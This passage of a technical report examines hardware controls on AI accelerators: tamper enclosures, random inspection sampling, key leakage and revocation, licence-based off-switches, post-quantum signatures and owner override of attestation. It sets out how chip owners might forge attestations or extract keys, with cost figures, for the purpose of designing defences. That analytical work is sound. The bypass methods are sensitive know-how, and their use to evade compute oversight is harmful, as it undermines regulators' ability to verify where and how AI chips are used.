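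The best-known Level 4 products therefore have only historical certificates for now. Their meshes still work as well as they did in August, but a rule requiring current Level 4 certification could leave a chipmaker with few or no suppliers to learn from. Level 3 products are easier to buy. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* announces one, which existing customers can bring up to the new standard with a firmware update.

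### What the alarm should destroy

Erasing the device key is a sufficient response to tampering if the authority depends on attestation, because the chip can no longer sign reports and the attacker has no key to copy. Someone still has to notice that the chip has stopped reporting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the authority can investigate any that miss one.

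Erasure does much less to enforce an operating licence. A licensed chip needs no secret in order to compute, and an owner who wants to escape the licence would happily lose the device key if the chip kept working. In that case the alarm has to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways of doing so:

- Capacitors charge up during normal operation and, on an alarm, discharge a damaging voltage into critical parts of the chip. This needs no change to the main chip, so a manufacturer could add it to existing designs.
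- Thousands or millions of antifuses sit throughout the chip, which works only while they are in a particular pattern. The alarm burns the rest. A designer would have to build this in from the start.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, covers the chip. A small electrical pulse ignites it.

Armed forces already use something like the third option. Anderson describes military memory chips packed in steel cans with just enough thermite to destroy the chip without gas escaping from the can. A cloud company seems less likely to accept tens of thousands of such charges in its server halls.

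A gentler alternative is to encrypt something the accelerator needs to run, and to erase the decryption key when the chip detects tampering. O'Gara and colleagues mention encrypting the key a GPU needs to start up, and the calibration constants for its external connections. But every chip of a model may need the same firmware, so an attacker who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it to restart every chip that had erased its decryption key.

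### Enclosures that act as a PUF

Tamper alarms need power, so a battery-powered alarm stops working when its battery runs out. A PUF enclosure needs no battery, because each time the chip starts, it computes its key from measurements of the enclosure, much as an on-chip PUF derives a key from the chip's transistors.

The measurements might be the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure's wall, which vary slightly from one enclosure to the next. If an owner drills through the wall while the accelerator is unplugged, the measurements change. The chip then computes a different key at the next start and cannot decrypt the data that the original key protected, even if nothing detected the drilling. O'Gara and colleagues add that, once the chip has its key, the same circuits can monitor for intrusion and erase the key if they detect any.

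This arrangement would also let an authority check for tampering over the internet, without sending anyone to look at a seal. If the device key is encrypted under the enclosure's key, a valid signature is evidence that the enclosure was intact when the chip last started.

Error correction can hide tampering, because it can correct errors caused by physical damage as well as those caused by heat and ageing. The sevenfold repetition code, for example, allows three wrong readings in each group. If heat has already spoiled one, a small hole could spoil two more and the chip would still compute the original key. Designers can reduce this risk by using steadier sensors, which need less correction, and by grouping neighbouring measurements, so that a single hole is likely to spoil more readings in a group than the code can correct.

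Petrie and Aarne point out two further limits. Measuring the enclosure and generating the key might take seconds, but some attacks require a response within about a millisecond, so the design still needs active sensors while the accelerator is running. The key also passes through wires and registers each time the chip uses it, and the enclosure must be shaped so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without first destroying the PUF.

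### Why accelerators are hard to enclose

The IBM module is a small card that can sit in a sealed block. An NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat from two chips that would fit on a matchbox.

An enclosure can pass between the chip and its cooler, or go around both. The first arrangement puts a layer of material in the path of the heat. The temperature difference across that layer is

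ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, L the layer's thickness, k its thermal conductivity and A its area. Take a plastic sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, over chips with a combined area of 16 square centimetres. For 1,200 watts,

ΔT = 1,200 × 0.0001 / (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C

The heat would destroy the accelerator even if nobody attacked it. The same thickness of copper would add about a fifth of a degree, so a sensing layer in this position would have to conduct heat almost as well as metal while containing separate electrical tracks.

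If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, the heat has to leave through the wall. Fans need holes in the wall, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight line of sight. They also suggest using radio waves to check that nobody has disturbed the foam. O'Gara and colleagues describe the underlying method, in which a transmitter inside the enclosure senses how radio waves reflect off the enclosure's contents. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that researchers had tested only against metal probes. Liquid cooling is a neater solution because the coolant inside the enclosure can circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger in the wall.

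Data has to cross the wall too, and in enormous quantities. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its high-bandwidth memory, up to 900 with other GPUs over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast link between them) and up to 128 over the slower connection that leads to the wider network. Anything that crosses the boundary is exposed to the owner, so the accelerator should encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne put the cost at roughly 75 operations per byte and compare this with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second:

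| Traffic to encrypt | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 11% |
| NVLink | 3% |
| Connection to the wider network | 0.5% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could lower them, but they are still a strong reason to keep the memory inside the boundary.

Shipping can also set off a module's tamper response. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, well below the temperature at which a module might reasonably treat cold as an attack. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering modules throughout the journey, as carriers already do for refrigerated goods. A PUF enclosure would avoid most of these problems because it can be shipped without power.

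### Chip, board, server or rack

Petrie and Aarne's report describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a proposal to place an auditable processor beside the accelerator to check that the accelerator's work follows agreed rules. Several parties would jointly control these rules. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and accelerator from the owner, and could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server or a whole rack.

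Failures limit how large the enclosure can be, because nobody should be able to open it for repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of m accelerators in an enclosure fails in a year is then 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Chance of a failure within a year (illustrative) | Traffic that crosses the boundary | Main difficulty |
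|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 5% | NVLink and network, plus memory if it lies outside | The chipmaker has to build it in, and heat must pass through it |
| Board | 1 | 5% | NVLink and network | It must fit each model's board and cooler |
| Server | 8 | 34% | Network, plus NVLink if it runs between servers | Openings for coolant and cables |
| Rack | 72 | 98% | Network | Repairs, and one breach exposes 72 accelerators |

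On these assumptions, a rack of 72 accelerators would lose about 16 over five years. The operator could buy a rack with spares and use software to work around the failures, much as solid-state drives set aside extra memory. This suits racks like NVIDIA's NVL72, in which central switches connect the GPUs. It suits Google's accelerators less well, because they connect in a grid, where a single failure disrupts the routes between the others.

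A chip-sized boundary protects the key best. The chipmaker can add it early in the supply chain, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam to alter anything behind it. But only the chipmaker can add it, and a new chip design takes years. Server and rack enclosures can follow standard dimensions and go around existing hardware, so someone other than the chipmaker could build them much sooner. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes the ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server to reach FIPS 140-2 Level 4. This shows that a sealed server is possible, but not that a server full of accelerators can be sealed when each gives off a kilowatt.

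The boundaries can also be combined. A server enclosure would make it harder to bring an ion beam or a probe near the chip, and the chip's own protection would remain if the enclosure failed. For an authority that needs protection quickly, a tamper-evident server enclosure with the existing key storage inside looks like the realistic first step.

### What false alarms cost

A more sensitive alarm catches more attacks, but vibration, power surges, interference or heat also set it off more often. A bank with a dozen modules can tolerate an occasional false alarm, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a very low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster with thousands of accelerators.

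Consider an illustrative data centre with 100,000 accelerators, each of which has a 0.1% chance of erasing its keys by mistake in a given year:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false erasures a year

That is about two alarms a week. They would affect a small share of the hardware, well below the number of accelerators that would fail for ordinary reasons. But each alarm may interrupt a training run, and if it destroys the chip instead of erasing a key, the operator has to buy another.

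False alarms can also hide a dishonest owner's tampering. If they occur independently, the yearly total will usually fall between about 80 and 120. An owner who ruined 15 accelerators while learning to defeat the enclosure would bring the total to around 115, which is still within that range. The authority could guard against this by requiring the owner to hand over every accelerator that had erased its keys, so that it could be examined for drill marks. There would be about two a week to examine, which is manageable.

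### Inspection instead of trust in the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that no enclosure can reliably stop an owner with unlimited physical access from defeating a chip's attestation and its checks on signed firmware. But most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. A regulator could therefore rely on the chips' automated reports and send inspectors to examine a random sample.

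The scheme is meant to catch large training runs that break an agreed rule. At random moments, firmware on each chip records a hash of the part of the AI model in its memory. The owner keeps records that can account for every hash, and a register lists all the chips. An inspection has three steps:

1. The inspector confirms that the chip's serial number, which is often burned into the chip as well as printed on it, matches the one selected from the register.
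2. The inspector collects the recorded hashes and compares them with the owner's account.
3. The inspector looks for physical tampering with the recording mechanism.

The inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove the server's storage and send the server to a neutral site. An owner with trade secrets to protect may prefer the second option.

Petrie and Aarne would borrow methods for the physical check from nuclear treaty verification, which uses seals and round-the-clock cameras. Some Cold War seals apparently turned out to be breakable, but an owner would struggle to break and restore the seals on a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years of work, and that the result could be in use within one to three years.

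### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction q of their chips, and an inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − q of landing on an unaltered chip, so the chance that all n are unaltered is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The authority wants to find at least one altered chip with probability p, which means that the chance of missing them all must be no more than 1 − p:

(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p

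Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and the authority wants a 90% chance of finding at least one, it needs to inspect n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229.1 chips, or 230 after rounding up. If the owner has altered 0.1%, the authority needs to inspect about 2,300. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 230 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. Shavit expects one inspector to get through at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 230 inspections would take one inspector about three months.

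Shavit's formula applies the same reasoning to training runs. Here q is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one hash during the inspection period. If a chip records a hash every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95%. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and carries out a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy 314 of them for a year. Then q is about 0.3%, and the authority needs 771 inspections a year. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy many more chips, so 60 inspections a year would be enough.

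Several companies could each contribute a few chips to the same training run, perhaps on their government's orders. To catch this, the authority would have to treat all the world's chips as one fleet. Shavit calculates that finding a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, so the authority would have to recalculate it as factories produce more.

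### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula requires a random sample from a complete list. A chip that is not on the register can never be selected. The owner must also have no time to swap or repair a chip between learning of its selection and handing it over. If a selected chip is missing, the authority has to count it as altered, since the owner could otherwise hide tampering by discarding the chip. Honest owners would then have to keep broken accelerators until an inspector had seen them.

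It also assumes that an inspector who examines an altered chip always recognises the alteration. If inspectors spot only half of the alterations, the effective value of q is halved, and finding one altered chip when 1% of chips are altered takes 460 inspections instead of 230. An attack that leaves no physical mark, such as a software attack on the firmware, makes the effective value zero.

Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which breaks the rules only when it can still appear compliant. An openly hostile government would refuse the inspection.

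Within these limits, sampling works well against schemes that need many chips. A smuggler who wanted laptops to impersonate 1,000 missing accelerators out of 100,000 would need 1,000 copied keys, and 230 inspections would have a 90% chance of selecting at least one of the missing accelerators. But a cloud operator who wants to fake attestations to a customer may need only one key, and 230 inspections would have a 0.23% chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000. Repeating the inspections every month for a year would raise the chance to about 2.7%. Inspectors would have to examine 90,000 chips to reach 90% in a single round.

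## How far the protection holds, and limiting the harm from an extracted key

Inspectors have little chance of finding one altered chip among 100,000, so an authority that relies on device keys has to expect some keys to leak. NVIDIA and Intel both state in their documents which attacks they do not try to stop, which gives some idea of the risk. The authority can limit how useful each leaked key is.

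### What NVIDIA promises

NVIDIA built its confidential mode for cloud customers who do not fully trust the operator of the machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the attacks the mode should withstand, including software attacks, attempts to replay old data or reinstall old software, and basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between chips. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope.

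Gu and colleagues classify opening a chip's package to reach its internal connections as a sophisticated attack. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which gives a cloud customer some reassurance. But an owner with many chips can sacrifice some, and NVIDIA gives no assurance that the device key would stay secret under such an attack.

Confidential mode also depends on the TEE of an Intel or AMD processor in the host computer. The customer checks the GPU from inside a virtual machine that this TEE protects, so they first have to check that machine using an attestation signed with the processor's key. An operator who could forge that attestation could give the customer an unprotected virtual machine and control everything it reported about the GPU.

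A regulator can avoid part of this dependence by choosing the nonce and using its own computer to check the signature on the GPU's report. Because the GPU signs the report with its own key, the regulator can verify the GPU's identity and firmware without trusting the host. It would still need the host's attestation to learn which software was sending work to the GPU.

### Keys that researchers recovered in 2025

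According to Intel, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain the keys SGX uses to sign attestations. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham separately showed that physical access could expose the same kind of key. A later finding, TEE.fail, extended the first result to AMD processors and newer Intel ones. SC Media reports that the recovered keys could also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs.

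Intel replied that its memory encryption does not protect against attacks like the first two, as it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025), which describes an attack on newer processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

These findings show that a chipmaker may declare an attack out of scope even though a university team can carry it out. They are not evidence that anyone can extract a GPU's device key, because the recovered keys belonged to main processors.

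Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand how the machine is physically protected, and notes that data-centre companies can prove which machines are theirs. A customer could therefore accept attestations only from a well-guarded data centre run by a company it trusts. In chip governance, the keys must be kept secret from the chips' owner, so guards who work for that owner can't be relied on to protect them.

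### Why the reach of a leak matters

Suppose an attacker wants to impersonate n chips. The total cost is

C = F + n × c

where F is the fixed cost of developing the attack, including staff, equipment and ruined chips, and c is the further cost for each chip.

These figures are illustrative. Developing the attack costs $5 million. After that, each chip costs the attacker $1 if the whole product line shares one secret, which only has to be copied, or $20,000 if every chip has its own key, because the laboratory work has to be repeated each time.

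| Chips to impersonate | Total cost with a shared secret | Total cost with unique keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0 million | $5.02 million |
| 100 | $5.0 million | $7 million |
| 10,000 | $5.01 million | $205 million |
| 100,000 | $5.1 million | $2.0 billion |

Now suppose that each impersonated chip earns a smuggler an extra $10,000, written g. If g is greater than c, the attack makes a profit when

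n > F / (g − c)

With a shared secret, the smuggler breaks even at about 500 chips. With unique keys that cost $20,000 each to extract, the smuggler loses money on every chip. Doubling the fixed cost to $10 million would only raise the break-even point for a shared secret to about 1,000 chips, so a manufacturer with a large market to protect should usually focus on raising c, the cost per chip. However, that cost may fall with practice. At $4,000 per chip, the attack on unique keys would break even at about 830 chips.

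Unique keys give little protection against a cloud operator who needs only one key to deceive a customer, as the first row of the table shows. They also help little if a firmware flaw exposes keys, because the attacker can then run the same program on every chip, and c drops almost to zero. Caliptra falls between the two columns because finding its shared obfuscation key adds to F and reading each chip's fuses adds to c.

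NVIDIA gives every H100 its own identity key. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that the company keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This suggests that a copy exists outside the chip for a time, and therefore that a factory computer loads the key into the chip. Gu and colleagues left open whether the key is loaded this way. Someone who stole those copies before NVIDIA destroyed them would have thousands of unique keys at almost no cost per chip.

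### Revoking a leaked key

Once an authority learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the matching certificate by adding it to a published list. Anyone checking an attestation should consult the list and reject any certificate on it, even if its signatures are still valid.

TEE.fail set up a bot that produced false attestations with a genuine SGX key, so Intel had to update its revocation lists. Intel told everyone who checks SGX attestations to make sure their copy dated from after 9 November, twelve days after Intel announced the finding. It also warned that the false attestations would still pass in the checking tool supplied with the bot, because the tool came with an old revocation list.

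The same problem can arise with GPUs. Nertney notes that a customer with no internet connection may be checking against outdated data. A regulator that runs all its checks on its own computers can keep its list current more easily than thousands of customers can keep theirs.

Finding out about the leak is harder, because a smuggler who has extracted a key, unlike a researcher, has every reason to keep quiet. Revocation also doesn't stop an accelerator from computing. A smuggler whose keys the authority revoked could no longer pretend that the chips were in Malaysia, but could still use them in Shenzhen.

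If a whole product line shared the leaked key, the authority would have to either reject all the chips, including those of honest owners, or accept reports that anyone could forge. With a unique key in each chip, it can revoke only the chip whose key leaked. But NVIDIA burns the identity key into fuses, so that chip would permanently lose its identity, which would harm an honest buyer who bought it second-hand.

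### Certificates that expire quickly

An authority can also issue certificates that expire after, say, a week. A stolen attestation key then stops working within seven days, even if nobody notices the theft. A checker with an old revocation list will still reject the expired certificate, provided its clock is right. For 100,000 chips, the authority would issue about 14,300 certificates a day, or one every six seconds, which an ordinary server can easily handle.

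To get a new certificate, though, the chip has to prove its identity with a longer-lived key, such as the device key. Short-lived certificates therefore limit the damage from firmware flaws that expose only the attestation key, because the attacker cannot renew the certificate. They do little against an attacker who has read the device key from the fuses, who can renew every week for as long as the authority accepts that key. They also require the owner of an isolated data centre to carry in new certificates every week.

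### Spotting one identity in two places

If a chip and a laptop use the same key, an authority that keeps a central log may notice. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply signed with the key within 10 milliseconds, and a landmark in San Francisco, about 13,600 km away, later receives one just as quickly. By the limit from the second section, each signer was within 1,500 km of its landmark, so the two were at least 10,600 km apart. An airliner would need almost 12 hours to cover that distance, so if the replies came an hour apart, two machines must hold the key.

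NVIDIA's attestation service already keeps something like the start of such a log. Nertney explains that it stores each nonce with a hash of the device's public key for 24 hours, so that it can reject a repeated request. But each server keeps these records only in its own memory, and an authority would need a shared record that also included the time and the landmark.

This kind of check works best against an owner who copies one key onto many machines, or who sells a copy while continuing to use the chip. The smuggler with a laptop in Malaysia can avoid it by never letting the chip in Shenzhen answer. The log would then show one machine in one place, as it would for a compliant owner. The authority would have to send an inspector to find the missing chip.

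### Renewal after a firmware flaw

A leaked attestation key is the easiest to replace, because installing corrected firmware gives each H100 a new one, as in DICE. Restarting the chip does not change the key, because the same firmware always produces the same one.

The authority must decide how long to keep accepting the old firmware. If it stops at once, it rejects every honest owner who has not yet installed the update. If it allows 30 days, an attacker can use the leaked keys for 30 days. If the flaw exposed the device key, new firmware will not help, because the attacker can certify their own attestation key.

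### An off-switch that holds only public keys

All these remedies deal with a secret that has already leaked. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* removes the secret from the chip, at least for operating licences. The design places thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator, each of which controls some simple but necessary piece of its logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each block works as follows:

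1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls is off.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block switches its logic off until another licence arrives.

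Petrie made the blocks switch off by default because an authority cannot reliably send a "stop" signal to a chip that an owner has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

An old licence would work again only if a block produced the same nonce twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about one in 10²⁵.

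The blocks would take up little room. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, and compact designs for it need about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Spreading the check over so many blocks raises the cost per chip of getting around it. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Suppose each alteration succeeded 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of altering 5,001 blocks without a failure would be

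0.999⁵⁰⁰¹ ≈ 0.0067

or about one chip in 150. The real figures are unknown, and the calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one by one. A mistake in the design that all the blocks share could let the attacker bypass them together. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs and physical layouts on the same chip.

An owner who reads every bit in a block finds only a public key, but without a private key the off-switch can't be used for attestation. A nonce is a random number, which a laptop can generate as easily as a chip can. This does no harm to licensing, because a licence for a nonce generated on a laptop will not start any accelerator. But if the authority asked for the chip's location or firmware version, it could not tell the chip's answer from a laptop's. Petrie suggests that later versions might produce a signed log of the work they had allowed. Each block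 would then need a private key, which the owner could try to extract.

In the main version, the nonce does not identify the chip, so an accomplice can obtain licences for smuggled accelerators more easily than in Petrie's firmware design.

The off-switch is still a proposal. The makers of leading accelerators would have to build it into new designs, which takes years, and older chips would remain in use for years after that. A faulty block could stop an honest owner's chip. Data centres that isolate their machines may object to sending out nonces, because the nonces could conceal other data. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, but 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes.

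### If the mathematics fails

All the protections described so far assume that nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key. Someone who found a fast way to do so could get the private key without a laboratory or access to the chip.

Unique keys are a poor defence against this, because an attacker could choose the keys with the widest reach.

| Private key the attacker works out | What the attacker could do | Reach |
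|---|---|---|
| One chip's device key | Sign reports as that chip | One identity |
| Manufacturer's certificate key | Create certificates for chips that do not exist | Unlimited |
| Manufacturer's firmware key | Make chips accept altered firmware | Every chip that trusts the key |
| Authority's licence key | Issue licences | Every chip in the scheme |

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

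They did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses extend to the H100's identity key or to the signature check in Petrie's main off-switch design, both of which use elliptic-curve schemes.

A software company can change its algorithms in six months, but chipmakers have a harder task because they fix parts of the root of trust in silicon. Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in guidance for the most sensitive government systems that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's life, and that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement" (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for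 National Security Systems* reports that the NSA wants buyers to prioritize these components.

### What a chipmaker can still change

The signature check on the first piece of firmware is the hardest part to repair. Code fixed in the chip performs it, and if the algorithm the designer chose fails, an owner can forge a signature on altered firmware. The manufacturer cannot correct the check with an update, because the fixed code runs before any update does. A licence key in mask ROM cannot be changed either.

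Whether a chip can recover from a break of its elliptic-curve signature scheme depends on what its fuses hold. In Caliptra they hold a random root secret, from which the chip computes its signing key by a one-way calculation. Breaking the scheme would reveal the signing key but not the root secret, so new firmware could use the same secret to compute a key for a different scheme. Nertney describes the H100's fuses as holding the private key itself. In that case, breaking the scheme would reveal the fuses' contents, and the attacker could also compute any new key that the chip derived from those contents alone.

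The manufacturer would also have to certify the new key, which is easier before the old signature scheme is broken. Until then, the chip can sign its new public key with its old device key and send it to the manufacturer over the internet. Afterward, anyone can forge that request, so the manufacturer would have to connect to each chip in person.

### Choosing the replacement

The NSA has already chosen replacements for the systems it oversees. Stern (2026) lists ML-DSA-87 for general signatures, LMS or XMSS for signing firmware, and long versions of the SHA-3 hash for use inside hardware, such as during secure boot. An accelerator could sign attestations with ML-DSA, while its boot code used LMS to check firmware.

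LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. In the simplest scheme of this kind, the signer chooses two random numbers for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hash of every number. To sign, the signer reveals the first number of a pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. The signer can use each set of numbers only once, because two signatures would reveal both numbers in many of the pairs, and a forger could combine them to sign a third message.

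LMS and XMSS join many one-time keys under a single public key, and the signer must record which ones it has used. This is easy for a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year in a guarded building. An accelerator that signed its attestations this way would have to keep the record itself, and an owner who restored an old copy of the record could make it use the same one-time key twice. To prevent this, the accelerator would need a counter that cannot go backwards, like the antifuse counters described earlier. Checking an LMS signature requires no such record, so LMS suits boot code well.

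ML-DSA keeps no record of past signatures, but its security depends on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, though only at sizes far beyond those in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-DSA. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to build systems whose algorithms they can replace quickly. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards, according to Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026).

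Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest schemes available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the result lowered the company's long-term confidence in the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme and a candidate for a future standard. No production system was using HAWK, but a chipmaker that had built it into hardware as the only signature scheme would now be relying on a weakened one.

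Requiring two signatures from unrelated schemes is therefore safer, and an authority could do this with Caliptra's certificates. If the chip or the authority accepted either signature, a forger could choose the weaker scheme, and adding the second scheme would make the system less secure. The same danger arises when a manufacturer adds a new algorithm by update but leaves the old one working. The chip needs a permanent way to disable the old algorithm, such as a fuse, so that an owner can't switch back to it.

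Post-quantum signatures would also make the off-switch larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Storing one in SRAM, at six transistors a bit, would take about 220,000 transistors, more than five times the size of Petrie's entire block. Sending a separate signature to each of 10,000 blocks would take 46 megabytes per round of licences.

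Petrie proposes adding blocks that do not use public keys. One type shares a 256-bit key with the authority, which makes the block small but puts a secret back on the chip. Petrie would give each block a different key, so reading one key would not unlock the other blocks. But the authority would have to store every key. If every block on a million chips worked this way, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes, which a thief could carry away on one small drive.

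Another type of block uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into the block and gives the authority a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of these bits, and a valid licence must contain them. After 100 licences, or more than five years of monthly use, an eavesdropper would know at most 5,000 of the bits and typically have to guess about 25 of the 50. Trying all 2²⁵ possibilities at one per second would take about a year. A few such blocks could keep a chip locked even if every signature scheme on it failed.

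### How ready the chips are

Caliptra's certificates already include a post-quantum signature, but the H100's identity key is conventional. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell without naming its algorithms, so it is unclear from their account which signatures the newer GPUs can make or check. An authority would need to ask NVIDIA separately about the boot code, the device key and the attestation key, since one may support post-quantum signatures even if the others don't.

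MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures on their most important systems. An accelerator bought now would be five years old by then, and many operators would be ready to replace it anyway. An authority cannot count on owners abroad to do the same, because an owner who benefits from forged reports has no reason to replace the chips that make them possible. The authority's only remedy would be to stop trusting anything those chips sign.

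## The owner's claim to control what the chip reports

Someone who buys an accelerator may run it, resell it or destroy it, but if the device key is well protected, they can't make the chip sign a false report. A regulator wants this restriction, but critics of an earlier generation of security hardware called the same restriction a design flaw and proposed a way to remove it.

### Owner override

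In the early 2000s Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD backed "trusted computing", a plan to add security hardware to ordinary PCs. Its main component was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that held keys and recorded hashes of the software the PC had loaded. The TPM could sign those hashes for a website or another computer, much as an accelerator signs an attestation.

Seth Schoen, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, liked most of the plan. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) welcomed hardware that kept programs out of each other's memory and stored keys where a virus could not copy them. Schoen objected to attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what software the computer is running. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly refused to serve rival browsers, people set their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. A signed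 report would have made that impossible, and any company with enough market power could then have dictated what software its customers used.

Schoen's remedy was owner override, an idea that Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had already made public. An owner who is physically at the machine can order the chip to sign hashes of the owner's choice instead of the ones it recorded. Suppose an accelerator's owner has altered the firmware to switch off a usage meter. With override, the exchange would go like this:

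1. The authority sends a nonce, N.
2. The chip has recorded h, the hashes of the altered firmware.
3. The owner goes to the machine, proves that they are the owner, and enters h*, the hashes of the approved firmware.
4. The chip signs N ‖ h* with its device key.
5. The authority verifies the signature, finds h* on its list of approved versions and passes the chip.

Override changes only what the key may sign and never reveals the key to the owner. It also keeps the benefit that Schoen valued. If a virus alters the software, the next report will show the change, because override requires someone to be physically present at the machine.

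Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* judged that owner override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen reported that companies in the industry had so far resisted the idea.

### What override does to the evidence

Let q be the share of owners who have altered their firmware, and f the chance that such an owner can still obtain a pass. If honest owners always pass, the share of altered chips among those that pass is

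q × f / (q × f + 1 − q)

Suppose 5% of owners cheat. If the key is well protected and only 1% of cheaters get around the protection, about one in 1,900 chips that pass has altered firmware. With override, every cheater can pass, so f is 1 and the formula gives q, the same 5% that the authority estimated before it asked.

Some checks would still work with override, however. The device key stays inside the chip, so a signature still shows which chip replied, and location checks still work. Operating licences would also work, because they do not rely on the chip's signature. An authority that only wanted to find smuggled chips could probably accept override, but it would be unacceptable to one that wanted to know the firmware version or how much computing a chip had done.

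Schoen acknowledged that override would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers without trusting their owners, such as the makers of online games that attract cheats. In 2003 no PC could offer that kind of trust, so Schoen could say that override took nothing away. But CNAS reports that many multiplayer games now use the TPM to stop cheating. A regulator of AI chips also needs to trust remote computers without trusting their owners, and has far more at stake than a game company.

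Stanford CIS (2003) compared override with a law against misusing attestation. Under such a law, the chip would always report truthfully, and the state would punish companies that used the reports to shut out competitors. But a company can easily present an anti-competitive motive as a security need. The post endorsed neither solution, and suggested that lawyers would probably prefer the law and technologists the override. If an authority distrusts the chip's owner, firmware reports and usage totals give it evidence only under the law.

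### Anderson and Stallman

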